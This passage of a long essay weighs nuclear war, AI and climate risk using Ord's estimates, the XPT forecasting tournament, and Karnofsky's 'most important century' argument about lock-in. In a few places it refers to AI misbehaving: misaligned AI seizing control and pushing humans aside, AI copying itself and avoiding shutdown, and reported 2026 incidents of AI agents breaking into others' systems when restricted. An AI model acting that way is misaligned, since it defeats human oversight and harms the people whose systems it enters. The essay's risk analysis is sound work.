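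Even if civilisation recovered, its values might be worse. The abolition of slavery, votes for women and tolerance of other religions may have depended on particular events, and people who had lived through famine and war might not make the same changes. They might also do better than we have, perhaps because they feared war more. If we assume a 10% chance of a large war, a 20% chance that it causes collapse, and an average loss of a tenth of the future's value among societies that recover, the expected loss is about 0.2%. That is twice the loss from never recovering in the middle case above, so anyone confident that the survivors' values would be worse can make a stronger case for the long-run importance of nuclear war from those values than from extinction.

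The last reply is that nuclear war could lead to lasting authoritarian rule even without a general collapse. Governments would ration food, close borders and suspend elections, and the National Academies list the loss of civil liberties among the likely social effects. Emergency powers often outlast the emergency. However, dictatorships have always ended when rulers died, economies failed or armies changed sides, and a government weakened by nuclear war would struggle to prevent all of these permanently. Like climate change, nuclear war could bring such a regime to power but would not give it the means to last forever.

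Only someone who chose estimates near the top of all three ranges would therefore put the direct risk from nuclear war as high as Ord puts the risk from AI. Denkenberger's early model implied an even higher figure, a 25% loss over a century. The expert survey supports a high figure for war, and Xia and colleagues make a high figure for collapse plausible, but no comparable evidence supports a 50% chance that humanity never recovers.

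### A war that comes before advanced AI

Another argument for putting nuclear war first is that AI's effect on humanity's future depends on whether a nuclear war happens before advanced AI is developed. Such a war could happen tomorrow, and it could kill the researchers, destroy the data centres and end the supply of chips, so that advanced AI arrived centuries later or under different people's control.

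The longer advanced AI takes to arrive, the more likely a nuclear war is to come first. At the yearly rate implied by the median expert in the survey by Williams and colleagues, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe is 2.4% within ten years and about 9% within forty. At the superforecasters' rate, the chances are 0.5% and 2%. Only some nuclear wars would stop work on AI. A war between India and Pakistan might do little damage to laboratories in California or Beijing, while one between the United States and China could destroy the leading laboratories in both countries.

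The removal measure can make the world appear safer with the threat of nuclear war than without it. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a war comes first and prevents advanced AI for the rest of the century, and that AI would otherwise have Ord's one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe. That chance of war would remove 0.2 percentage points of AI risk this century, twice the 0.1 points that Ord attributes to nuclear war directly. This happens only because the measure covers just a hundred years, and a ban that delayed AI until after 2100 would appear to reduce risk for the same reason. If the survivors rebuilt and then faced a 15% chance of existential catastrophe from AI instead of 10%, perhaps because countries trusted each other less, the same chance of war would add 0.1 points of AI risk in the long run.

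A war could also change AI's development without stopping it. Armies might take over the surviving laboratories, or leadership might pass to countries that stayed out of the fighting. In the earlier example, where an AI future is worth either 55 or 90, a war that cut the chance of the better future from 50% to 30% would lower the expected value by 7 units. A 2% chance of such a war would lower it by 0.14 units. Raising the chance of the better future by two percentage points through better decisions about AI would gain 0.7 units, five times as much as eliminating the 2% chance of war. A conventional war could also have this effect. An invasion of Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips, could disrupt AI development before anyone used a nuclear weapon, in which case the effect should be attributed to great-power war in general.

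Nuclear war could come before advanced AI and interrupt its development, but this matters only in proportion to how likely it is. If the chance is 2%, such wars can reduce the expected value of humanity's future by at most 2%, even if every one of them destroys all of that value. That is a fifth of the loss that Ord's estimate attributes to AI. The limit is higher for someone who expects advanced AI only near the end of the century, since the median expert's rate gives about a 17% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100. That person could consistently rank nuclear war above AI, but only if they also believed that most of those wars would stop AI's development and that humanity would rarely recover from them.

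## What forecasting tournaments and expert surveys show

Ord's ordering is one person's judgement, as are most of the replies to it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test predictions, put the same questions to 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The experts included 32 specialists in AI and nine in climate change.

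The economist Ezra Karger, one of the tournament's organisers, described its four stages in a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Over five months, the participants wrote more than five million words of explanation.

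The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring. Participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and earned a higher score for getting close. The weakness of reciprocal scoring is that a person can score well by knowing what others believe, even if those beliefs are wrong. The organisers also gave prizes for good written explanations.

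### Catastrophe and extinction by 2100

The organisers defined a global catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They counted any fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction. The table gives median forecasts for 2100. Those for AI come from Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, and those for nuclear weapons from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*

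| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | – | 0.01% | 1% |
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The first three rows cover specialists in each row's danger, with about 30 for AI, 13 for nuclear weapons and only seven for pathogens. The last row covers experts in every field. Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the organisers asked about pathogens only in surveys before and after the tournament, because they feared open discussion would spread dangerous ideas.

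Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing their extinction estimates by their catastrophe estimates gives about an 18% chance that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction, compared with about 2% for a nuclear one. On these estimates, someone who wants to prevent the deaths of a billion people could put nuclear war first, while someone concerned only with extinction would put AI first.

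The participants' written arguments help explain the difference. Many thought nuclear weapons could kill a tenth of humanity only if countries fired many of them at cities or the war caused a severe nuclear winter. To cause extinction, a war would also have to kill people in the Arctic, on isolated Pacific islands and across the less heavily targeted Southern Hemisphere. Some similarly argued that AI would gain little from killing people in remote places. Others replied that an AI system could use many methods, including engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, and might need to succeed only once.

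The experts' medians, by contrast, put AI ahead of nuclear weapons in both columns. The two groups disagree about the size of the risks but give nearly the same ratio for extinction. AI is 5.1 times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause it on the superforecasters' figures, and 5.5 times as likely on the experts'. Ord's ratio for AI and nuclear war is 100, so Hadshar's claim that the superforecasters agree with him on the ratios between risks is wrong for this pair. Part of the gap may arise because Ord also counts outcomes other than extinction, such as a permanent loss of human control that leaves billions of people alive.

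The order also depends on the date. These are the superforecasters' medians:

| Outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, but that AI was the more likely cause by 2050. Their forecasts imply a risk of nuclear catastrophe of roughly 0.04% to 0.07% a year throughout the period, whereas they placed nearly all the risk from AI after 2030, when they expected more capable systems. If such systems arrive sooner than they expected, AI should also become the more likely cause of extinction sooner.

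The order of the medians can also differ from how most individuals rank the risks. Suppose three forecasters put the risk from AI at 1%, 3% and 5%, and the risk from nuclear war at 2%, 4% and 0%, respectively. The median is 3% for AI and 2% for nuclear war, yet two of the three think nuclear war is the greater danger. Most superforecasters probably did rank AI first for extinction, given the fivefold gap between the medians, but the medians alone don't prove it.

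### No extinction question about climate change

The tournament had no question about extinction or global catastrophe from climate change. According to Williams, the human-caused dangers it covered were AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks. The climate questions covered topics like global temperature and the cost of clean technology. A separate question about non-human causes covered events such as asteroid impacts.

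The missing figure for extinction from climate change can't be found by subtraction. The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was 1%, and their medians for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens of all kinds and non-human causes add up to about 0.47%. The remaining 0.53% is larger than their figure for AI. But the organisers asked about the total separately, and medians of different questions need not add up. The remainder could reflect climate change, unknown dangers or inconsistent answers, so the results don't support any ranking of climate change.

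### Why the figures are uncertain

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. If the two groups had reasoned well from the same evidence, their views should have converged over months of argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

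Fatigue probably contributed. In comments under the announcement, several participants said that the work took longer than they expected and that slow written exchanges were a poor way to debate such a complex subject. One reader pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Williams expects that the biorisk experts were more worried than people at an ordinary health security conference would be. Recruiting so many experts with ties to the movement could have raised the group's estimates for every danger, perhaps most of all for AI, which many effective altruists consider the greatest.

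People who gave high figures for AI tended to give high figures for nuclear weapons and pathogens as well, which suggests that a general view of how fragile the world is affects all the forecasts. But the experts were not pessimistic about everything. Karger told Rodriguez that both groups put the chance of extinction from non-human causes at about 0.004%. They disagreed much more about the human-caused dangers, which have no long record to consult.

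Another problem is that estimates of small probabilities depend on how people express them. In a parallel survey, members of the public gave far lower estimates of extinction risk when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. A reader of the announcement described the difference as a factor of a million, which would reduce the public's 2% estimate for extinction from nuclear weapons to 1 in 50 million.

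An employee of the institute replied that the effect had surprised the team but was probably weaker among experts, who had already thought about the subject, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. Nobody had tested this on either group. Even an effect a thousandth as large as the public's would change estimates by a factor of a thousand, which is the difference between 1% and 1 in 100,000. Karger acknowledged that researchers do not know how to obtain good forecasts of very unlikely events, because most of what they know about forecasting comes from questions with true probabilities between 20% and 80%.

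The nuclear forecasts show how inconsistent the answers can be. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, by 2050. In the later nuclear survey, superforecasters gave only a 1% chance of a nuclear catastrophe that killed more than ten million people by 2045. The smaller catastrophe should be more likely, because any war that kills 800 million people also kills ten million. The earlier deadline explains only part of the difference, since the tournament's figure would still imply about 1.4% over the shorter period.

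People with the best reciprocal scores, which measure skill at predicting other people's answers, gave lower estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. The median was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of AI experts, who numbered only five, it was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. The scores are not a good reason to prefer the low figures, because people who are good at predicting others' answers may not be good at predicting the distant future. Superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting one another, and they are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

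Asking about AI and pathogens separately may also split a single danger in two. If someone used AI to design a disease that killed most of humanity, one forecaster might count the deaths under AI and another under pathogens. In a later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists in biosecurity and laboratory biology put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities. The survey did not rank AI against nuclear war or climate change, but its results suggest that many specialists see AI as a cause of biological risk. The removal measure would count that risk under both AI and pathogens.

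### The accuracy check of 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the result AI achieved.

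| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts, by contrast, overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with the groups' respective forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million. Slower progress on such technology makes it harder to limit warming, but it is not evidence of whether warming could end civilisation.

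Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but the typical participant failed to beat two simple rules: assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy considerably, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule. Many questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events that didn't happen, which favoured the simple rules.

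The institute had hoped the results would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of risk by 2100. People who expected extinction predicted the next three years about as well as people who thought it very unlikely.

### What faster AI progress implies for the risk

The superforecasters' errors about AI suggest that their estimates of AI risk were too low only to the extent that those estimates relied on an expectation of slow progress. As in Ord's calculation, the risk is the chance that advanced AI arrives within the period multiplied by the chance that disaster follows, and test scores are evidence mainly about its arrival.

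After the tournament, the organisers asked what the risk of extinction by 2100 would be if, by 2070, AI existed that could fully replace human labour at low cost or transform the economy as deeply. On this assumption, the median estimate rose from 0.225% to 1% among the 78 superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. A superforecaster who became certain that such AI would arrive by 2070, and changed no other belief, would therefore have reason to raise their estimate to about 1%, which is still a sixth of the experts' estimate on the same assumption.

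Faster progress might also change the chance of disaster once advanced AI exists, by leaving less time to make systems safe or by supplying better tools for defending against them. A gold-medal score in mathematics doesn't show which effect is larger. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, are better evidence on this question than any test score, because they show what capable systems sometimes do when people try to restrict them.

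Even the move to 1% would raise the estimated risk of extinction from AI to about 13 times the superforecasters' figure for nuclear weapons, up from three times for the people who answered both AI questions.

### Sceptics and worried experts work together

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller project to find out why people disagreed so much about AI. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The worried group were specialists recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by other effective altruists. Over eight weeks the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical member of the worried group spent 31.

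From start to end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically important intellectual tasks by 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 90% and the worried group at 88%. But they disagreed about how soon AI would become far more capable than people in every relevant field, and about what would happen then. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone would remain difficult. The worried group pointed out that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, had driven many large mammals to extinction.

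Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. The worried group also said a long war between major powers would change their estimate a great deal, perhaps because governments would rush to build more powerful AI. On average, participants expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates by only about one percentage point.

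The sceptics and the worried group disagreed much less about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being in that time. The median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force determining what happens was 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. A gap of four centuries is very small compared with a future that could last millions of years. Someone can therefore think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely this century and still expect AI to influence humanity's trajectory more than climate change or nuclear war.

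### How far the estimates settle order and size

As with Ord's figures, an error can reverse the order only if it affects one danger more than another. For extinction by 2100, the error would have to be about fivefold in the tournament's figures, compared with a hundredfold in Ord's. Using different forecasters for different dangers is enough to change the order. Someone who trusted the nuclear experts about nuclear war (0.55%) and the superforecasters about AI (0.38%) would put nuclear war first, though that choice is hard to justify because the organisers recruited the nuclear and AI experts in the same way.

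When the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI. But when asked after the tournament how they would divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of the risks, superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk and put AI second. They may have thought that AI was more neglected than nuclear risk, but not that it was a larger danger.

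The size of the AI risk is much less certain than its rank. In the smaller project, the sceptics' final estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe this century was 0.12%, while the worried group's was 20%, about 167 times higher. In the earlier example, a one-in-fifty chance of securing the better of two AI futures was worth about as much as averting 0.9 percentage points of extinction risk. That chance is worth more than eliminating the AI risk entirely if the sceptics are right, but less than cutting the risk from 20% to 19% if the worried group is right.

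## Karnofsky's argument that AI could make this the most important century

The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's smaller project expected AI to replace humans as the main force determining what happens, but not until around 2450. Karnofsky thinks it could happen this century. He made the case in 2021 in *The Most Important Century*, a series of eleven posts on his blog, Cold Takes. The series draws on several years of research at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker he co-founded.

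His argument has four premises:

1. People will probably build PASTA this century. The name stands for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement" and means AI that can do the human work of research.
2. PASTA would make science and technology advance explosively.
3. The advance would bring a world in which humans as we know them are no longer the main force in events. Digital people might run it, or misaligned AI, or something equally unfamiliar.
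4. That world could remain stable for billions of years, so the way it begins could determine most of what follows.

None of these premises requires a catastrophe. If people built PASTA safely and a small group then used it to settle how everyone would live for the next billion years, AI would have determined humanity's trajectory without killing anyone. By this measure, AI could matter more than climate change and nuclear war even if it posed less direct risk.

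### Two definitions and their probabilities

Karnofsky gives his phrase two meanings in *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*. In the weaker sense, this is the most important century for humanity, because it is the best chance people will ever have to influence a future run by beings unlike them. In the stronger sense, it is the most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy, because the values of this period become locked in and spread to other stars.

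| Claim | Karnofsky's estimate in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2036 | More than 10% |
| Transformative AI by 2060 | About 50% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | About two-thirds |
| Most important century for humanity, if something like PASTA arrives this century | At least 50% |
| Most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy, on the same condition | At least 25% |

Transformative AI is AI that would lead to a qualitatively different future, and PASTA is Karnofsky's main example. If the two terms mean the same thing, his figures imply at least a one-in-three chance that the weaker claim is true and a one-in-six chance that the stronger one is. The second figure happens to equal Ord's estimate of total existential risk, but it also includes futures that turn out wonderfully, and Karnofsky finds it very unclear whether the change would be good or bad.

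Karnofsky warns that his numbers are rough and says he chose the phrase "most important century" mainly as a wake-up call. But his argument depends on the probability being fairly high. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said there was "a really good chance" that this is the most important century. He was unsure that a 0.1% chance would lead to the same conclusions about money and talent.

Karnofsky's dates come mainly from a method called biological anchors, which compares the computing power needed to train an AI system with the computation performed by human brains or by the whole of animal evolution. In 2021 no AI model was even 1% as large as a human brain by this measure, but researchers expected brain-sized models to become affordable soon. He acknowledges that no field of experts studies such forecasts in the way climate scientists study warming. Since then, AI has passed several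 tests sooner than the forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected, which is a reason to move the dates earlier but is less relevant to the other three premises.

### From automated research to explosive growth

Karnofsky's summary, *The "most important century" blog post series*, explains the second premise through a loop that he thinks drove most of economic history. More food supported more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas produced more food. The loop stopped about two hundred years ago, when population growth levelled off and extra wealth no longer led to more people. PASTA could restart it, because companies would spend their profits on more computers, the computers would run more AI researchers, and the researchers' discoveries would bring in more profits.

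Growth of this kind keeps speeding up. If the economy took 20 years to double, and each later doubling took half as long as the one before, it would double infinitely many times within 40 years. Standard growth models produce infinite output in roughly this way when economists assume that machines do all the research. Energy and materials would run short long before output became infinite, so the models are useful only as a sign of how sudden the change could be.

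Karnofsky also argues that today's steady growth cannot last. At 2% a year, the world economy would grow in about 8,100 years by a factor of 10⁷⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the galaxy. Before then, growth must slow down, collapse or accelerate until it reaches physical limits. This is a good argument that the last two centuries are unusual, but it doesn't favour explosive growth over a slowdown.

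History provides some support for explosive growth, though researchers disagree about how to interpret it. Karnofsky's best guess is that growth has accelerated over thousands of years. Others see separate stages of foraging, farming and industry, each with its own growth rate. The economist Robin Hanson extrapolated from such stages in 2000 and found that in the next one, the economy might double every two weeks or less. Even if it doubled only every two years, it would be about a million times larger after forty years. But the extrapolation rests on only two recorded transitions, to farming and to industry.

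### Bottlenecks and AI as a normal technology

Karnofsky considers the premise of full automation the weakest part of his series. In *Weak point in "most important century": full automation*, he asks what would happen if AI could do 99% of research work but could not run experiments, or could not get regulatory approval.

A simple formula shows how much the missing part matters. If AI instantly does the tasks that take up a fraction f of researchers' time, and people do the rest at their usual speed, then

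speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

If AI could almost instantly do the work that now takes up 99% of research time, research would go a hundred times faster, enough to fit a century of research into a year, but if that share were 50%, research would go only twice as fast. Even if AI could do 99% of research tasks, those tasks may take up much less than 99% of the time, which would weaken Karnofsky's argument. An AI system might design a new drug in an afternoon, but doctors would still need years to find out whether the drug harmed patients.

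He replies that automating a few industries would be enough. If AI could improve computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes without human help, those industries could supply each other with energy, metal and computing power while hospitals and courts stayed the same. He admits that he has not shown in detail how to automate all the steps.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case against sudden change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy about as slowly as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, because owners first had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around them. *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk in the newsletter on the same theme, calls this reorganisation the adaptation phase and estimates it takes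 decades. According to the talk, this phase has not really started even in software engineering, where workers adopted AI early.

Much of this evidence concerns how quickly ordinary organisations change, but Karnofsky's loop requires rapid change only in the companies that build AI and a few of their suppliers. An AI company can adopt its own tools before hospitals do. But chip factories, mines and power stations also change slowly, since they take years to build and need land, permits and skilled workers. The two sides disagree most sharply about whether any group of industries could grow without help from the slower economy around it.

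AI could also change who holds power without explosive growth. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho warned in 2025 that, unless governments act, AI might create inequality far beyond anything in history, even without a growth take-off. He finds the closest precedent in colonialism's effects on the cultures of indigenous societies. If he is right, AI could still greatly influence humanity's trajectory even if the second premise fails.

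### AI research by AI in 2026

The automation of AI research is an early test of Karnofsky's loop. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders should treat the figure with caution. If the 26% were a share of researchers' time and Claude did the work instantly, the formula above would give a speed-up of about 35%, which is useful but far from an explosion. At 90%, the speed-up would be tenfold.

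A 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. A simplified example shows what would count as strong enough. Suppose a 10% improvement in AI helps researchers find a further improvement r times as large, which helps them find another r times as large again, and so on. Ignoring the way percentage gains compound, the total is

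10% / (1 − r)

The original 10% grows to 20% when r is 0.5 and to 100% when r is 0.9. Once r reaches 1, successive improvements no longer shrink, and progress continues until something else limits it, such as a shortage of chips. So even a loop too weak to sustain itself can make progress much faster, and a modest increase in its strength can have a very large effect.

The 2026 evidence counts against the claim that explosive growth has already begun, but much less against Karnofsky's argument, which is premised on AI that can do all the research people do. The rise from under 1% to 26% in seven months suggests that the share could soon be much higher, but the last tasks may be the hardest to automate, so nobody can safely assume the trend will continue to 100%.

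### A world run by digital people or AI

In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky introduced the idea of a digital person, a fully conscious person made of software who lives in a virtual environment. Someone could copy a digital person, run the copy faster or slower than a human brain, or reset it to an earlier state. A world of digital people might have no disease, poverty or violence, but whoever owns the computers might also have absolute power over everyone running on them.

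We don't know whether software can be conscious, and PASTA might not produce a way to copy a human mind. But digital people are only one possibility Karnofsky describes, and the third premise would also hold if misaligned AI took control. The premise would fail if AI did most of the research but people kept making the important decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something like this, with a growing share of human work spent directing and supervising AI.

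*How to make the best of the most important century?* ranks four ways the transition could go. In the worst, misaligned AI pursues its own goals and pushes humans aside. In the next-worst, rival countries with advanced technology race to expand into space or fight one another, and a single ruler might permanently control a large part of the galaxy. Countries might do better by agreeing in advance how many digital people each could create and where. The best option would be to delay every irreversible step while people decided together what kind of future they wanted, which Ord calls the "Long Reflection".

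Measured by its effect on humanity's long-run trajectory, AI's importance is the difference in value between the best and worst of these futures. Karnofsky does not put numbers on the four outcomes, and he notes that their ranking could change. For example, a race won by people who deliberately inflict suffering could be worse than a takeover by misaligned AI.

### How a society could become permanent

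Many rulers have wanted to keep their power forever, and all have failed. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, Karnofsky lists reasons for these failures and asks which of those reasons technology could remove.

| Source of change | Effect so far | What advanced technology might do |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing and death | Rulers die and their successors change course | Digital people need not age or die |
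| Population turnover | New generations bring new values | The same people could remain indefinitely |
| Disorder | Governments cannot watch or control everyone | Whoever runs a virtual world could monitor everyone in it |
| Natural events | Bad weather and shortages disrupt societies | People could control their surroundings, and digital people would need few resources |
| The wish to improve | Governments try to make lives better | Fewer improvements might remain to be made |

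Advanced AI could remove several causes of change at once, whereas a nuclear war or decades of droughts would worsen causes such as disorder and shortages.

Even a digital regime would suffer accidents, such as damaged memory or faulty copies. Karnofsky's answer is error correction, a method computers already use, which compares several copies of the same information to find and fix errors. Suppose a regime keeps three copies of its laws, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of corruption in a year, and every year restores any copy that differs from the majority. An error can survive only if two copies fail in the same year, which has a chance of about 3 in a million. With nine copies, five have to fail together, and the chance is about 1 in 8 trillion a year, or roughly 1 in 8,000 over a billion years.

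The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. A design flaw present in all nine, or a rebellion by the people who maintain them, could cause all nine to fail at once. Error correction also preserves any mistakes in what the founders wrote.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examined the mechanism more closely in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). They conclude that advanced AI could preserve detailed values and run institutions that pursue them competently for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. This would not require digital people, because AI systems could govern. But such an institution would need enough power to defend itself, which it might get if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. Their work makes lock-in more technically plausible, but leaves open how likely anyone is to gain that much power or to want it used for this purpose.

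Karnofsky adds that a free society might have to resist lock-in many times, and failing once would be enough to lock it in. If a free society had a 1% chance of choosing lock-in each century, it would have a 63% chance of doing so within 10,000 years. The repeated risk makes eventual lock-in more likely but weakens the case that this century is the most important, since most of the risk would come later. Karnofsky replies that digital people could think and act so fast that a great deal of history would fit into the decades before 2100.

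### Competition between societies

A government that controlled everything inside its borders could still lose a war. Karnofsky thinks competition is the source of change that technology is least likely to remove, and he credits this objection to Hanson.

In *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that a regime seeking total control tends to lose to less controlling rivals, because it has to pay for spies, restrict useful news and limit contact with foreigners. He finds Karnofsky's most vivid example, a virtual world that resets whenever the ruler is in danger, even less plausible. Digital people would have to do most of the real work, including building and powering the computers they live on, and a population reset to an earlier generation would no longer know how to do its jobs. Hanson does worry about two exceptions: a world government, which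 would have no rivals, and a situation in which defence is far cheaper than attack.

Karnofsky replied in the comments on Overcoming Bias that some things may be locked in with little sacrifice, since modern governments have differed enormously in ideology and respect for human rights while remaining within range of each other in wealth and military strength. Hanson answered that if lock-in depends on a world government or easy defence, Karnofsky should explain why one of these is likely, and that digital people have little to do with it. Karnofsky said that under such conditions he would worry much more about lock-in if governments had virtual worlds than if they had only today's technology. For example, a regime could make control easier by resetting people's minds while keeping the results of their research.

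The cost of control matters more while economies are still growing. If a free society grows at 5% a year and an equally large unfree one at 4.5%, the free one will be 2.6 times as large after 200 years and may be able to defeat its rival. Once both have reached the limits of technology, the unfree society's disadvantage stops compounding. A regime that spends a tenth of its output on control is then only a tenth weaker, and it could survive if defenders had even a modest advantage. Hanson's objection is therefore more convincing for the period of rapid growth than for the billions of years after it.

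Karnofsky gives three reasons why military competition might end altogether. The first country to develop PASTA, even by a few months, could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead in technology and take control of the Earth. The major powers might foresee this and divide the galaxy between them by treaty. Space settlements might also be so easy to defend that nobody would attack them. The first reason is an answer to Hanson's question about world government, but it relies on the explosive growth in the second premise. If AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, rivals will have decades to catch up.

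He then divides long-run futures into three kinds. In full discretionary lock-in, a government or coalition fixes whatever features of its society it chooses. In predictable competition, nobody chooses the outcome, but the most aggressive and hard-working beings come to fill most of the galaxy, perhaps doing little except striving for more resources. In true dynamism, societies stay free and unpredictable, possibly because people took deliberate steps to prevent the other two outcomes.

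Karnofsky argues that this century would be extraordinarily important if it decided which of the three futures humanity gets. Even in the dynamic future, the most consequential event might be the one that prevented lock-in. This makes the fourth premise easier to meet, since people alive now could matter by preventing lock-in as well as by causing it.

### What remains if nothing is locked in

Karnofsky thinks most of his argument holds even without lock-in. This century would still be humans' last chance to shape the move from a world they run to one run by something else, which is his weaker definition of the "most important century". He thinks lock-in is a real possibility that raises the stakes, but says he is far from confident about it.

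However, dropping lock-in matters a great deal when comparing AI with nuclear war. In the earlier example, the future was worth 55 or 90 units depending on how people built AI, a difference of 35. Suppose the future lasts 100 million years and every year counts equally, but other events erase that difference after 1,000 years. The difference is then worth only 0.00035 units. A 0.1% chance that nuclear war destroys a future worth 80 units lowers the expected value by 0.08 units, more than 200 times as much. Because extinction is permanent without any special mechanism, an influence on values has to last to matter as much as even a small chance of extinction.

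Some effects of the transition might persist even without lock-in. If misaligned AI displaced humanity, a later change in the AI's goals would not by itself return people to power. The kind of beings that exist after the transition could matter for as long as life continues, even if no ruler or ideology survived. The weaker claim therefore supports a large effect on trajectory if the change in who exists is hard to reverse and makes a lasting difference to how good life is. Without lock-in, that lasting difference cannot be assumed.

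### The hinge-of-history objections

Some philosophers doubt that any argument of this kind could be strong enough. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, William MacAskill (2020) considers the philosopher Derek Parfit's claim that "We live during the hinge of history". He judges it "quite unlikely to be true", at least as MacAskill himself defines it.

He measures how influential a time is by how much expected good a person can do then by spending a unit of resources directly rather than saving it for later. He distinguishes this from how pivotal a time is. If a hunter-gatherer could have changed the whole of human history but had no way of knowing it, that time was pivotal but not influential. If Karnofsky's premises are true, this century is pivotal. It is also influential only if people can tell which actions would help, which Karnofsky calls "a big 'if'".

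MacAskill's first argument is that, before considering any evidence, we should think it very unlikely that we live at the hinge of history. If humanity settles a thousandth of the galaxy's stars, a trillion trillion people may be yet to live. A randomly chosen member of that population would have a one in a million trillion chance of being among the million most influential. MacAskill accepts that there is evidence for the hinge of history, but he does not think it is strong enough to overcome such long odds.

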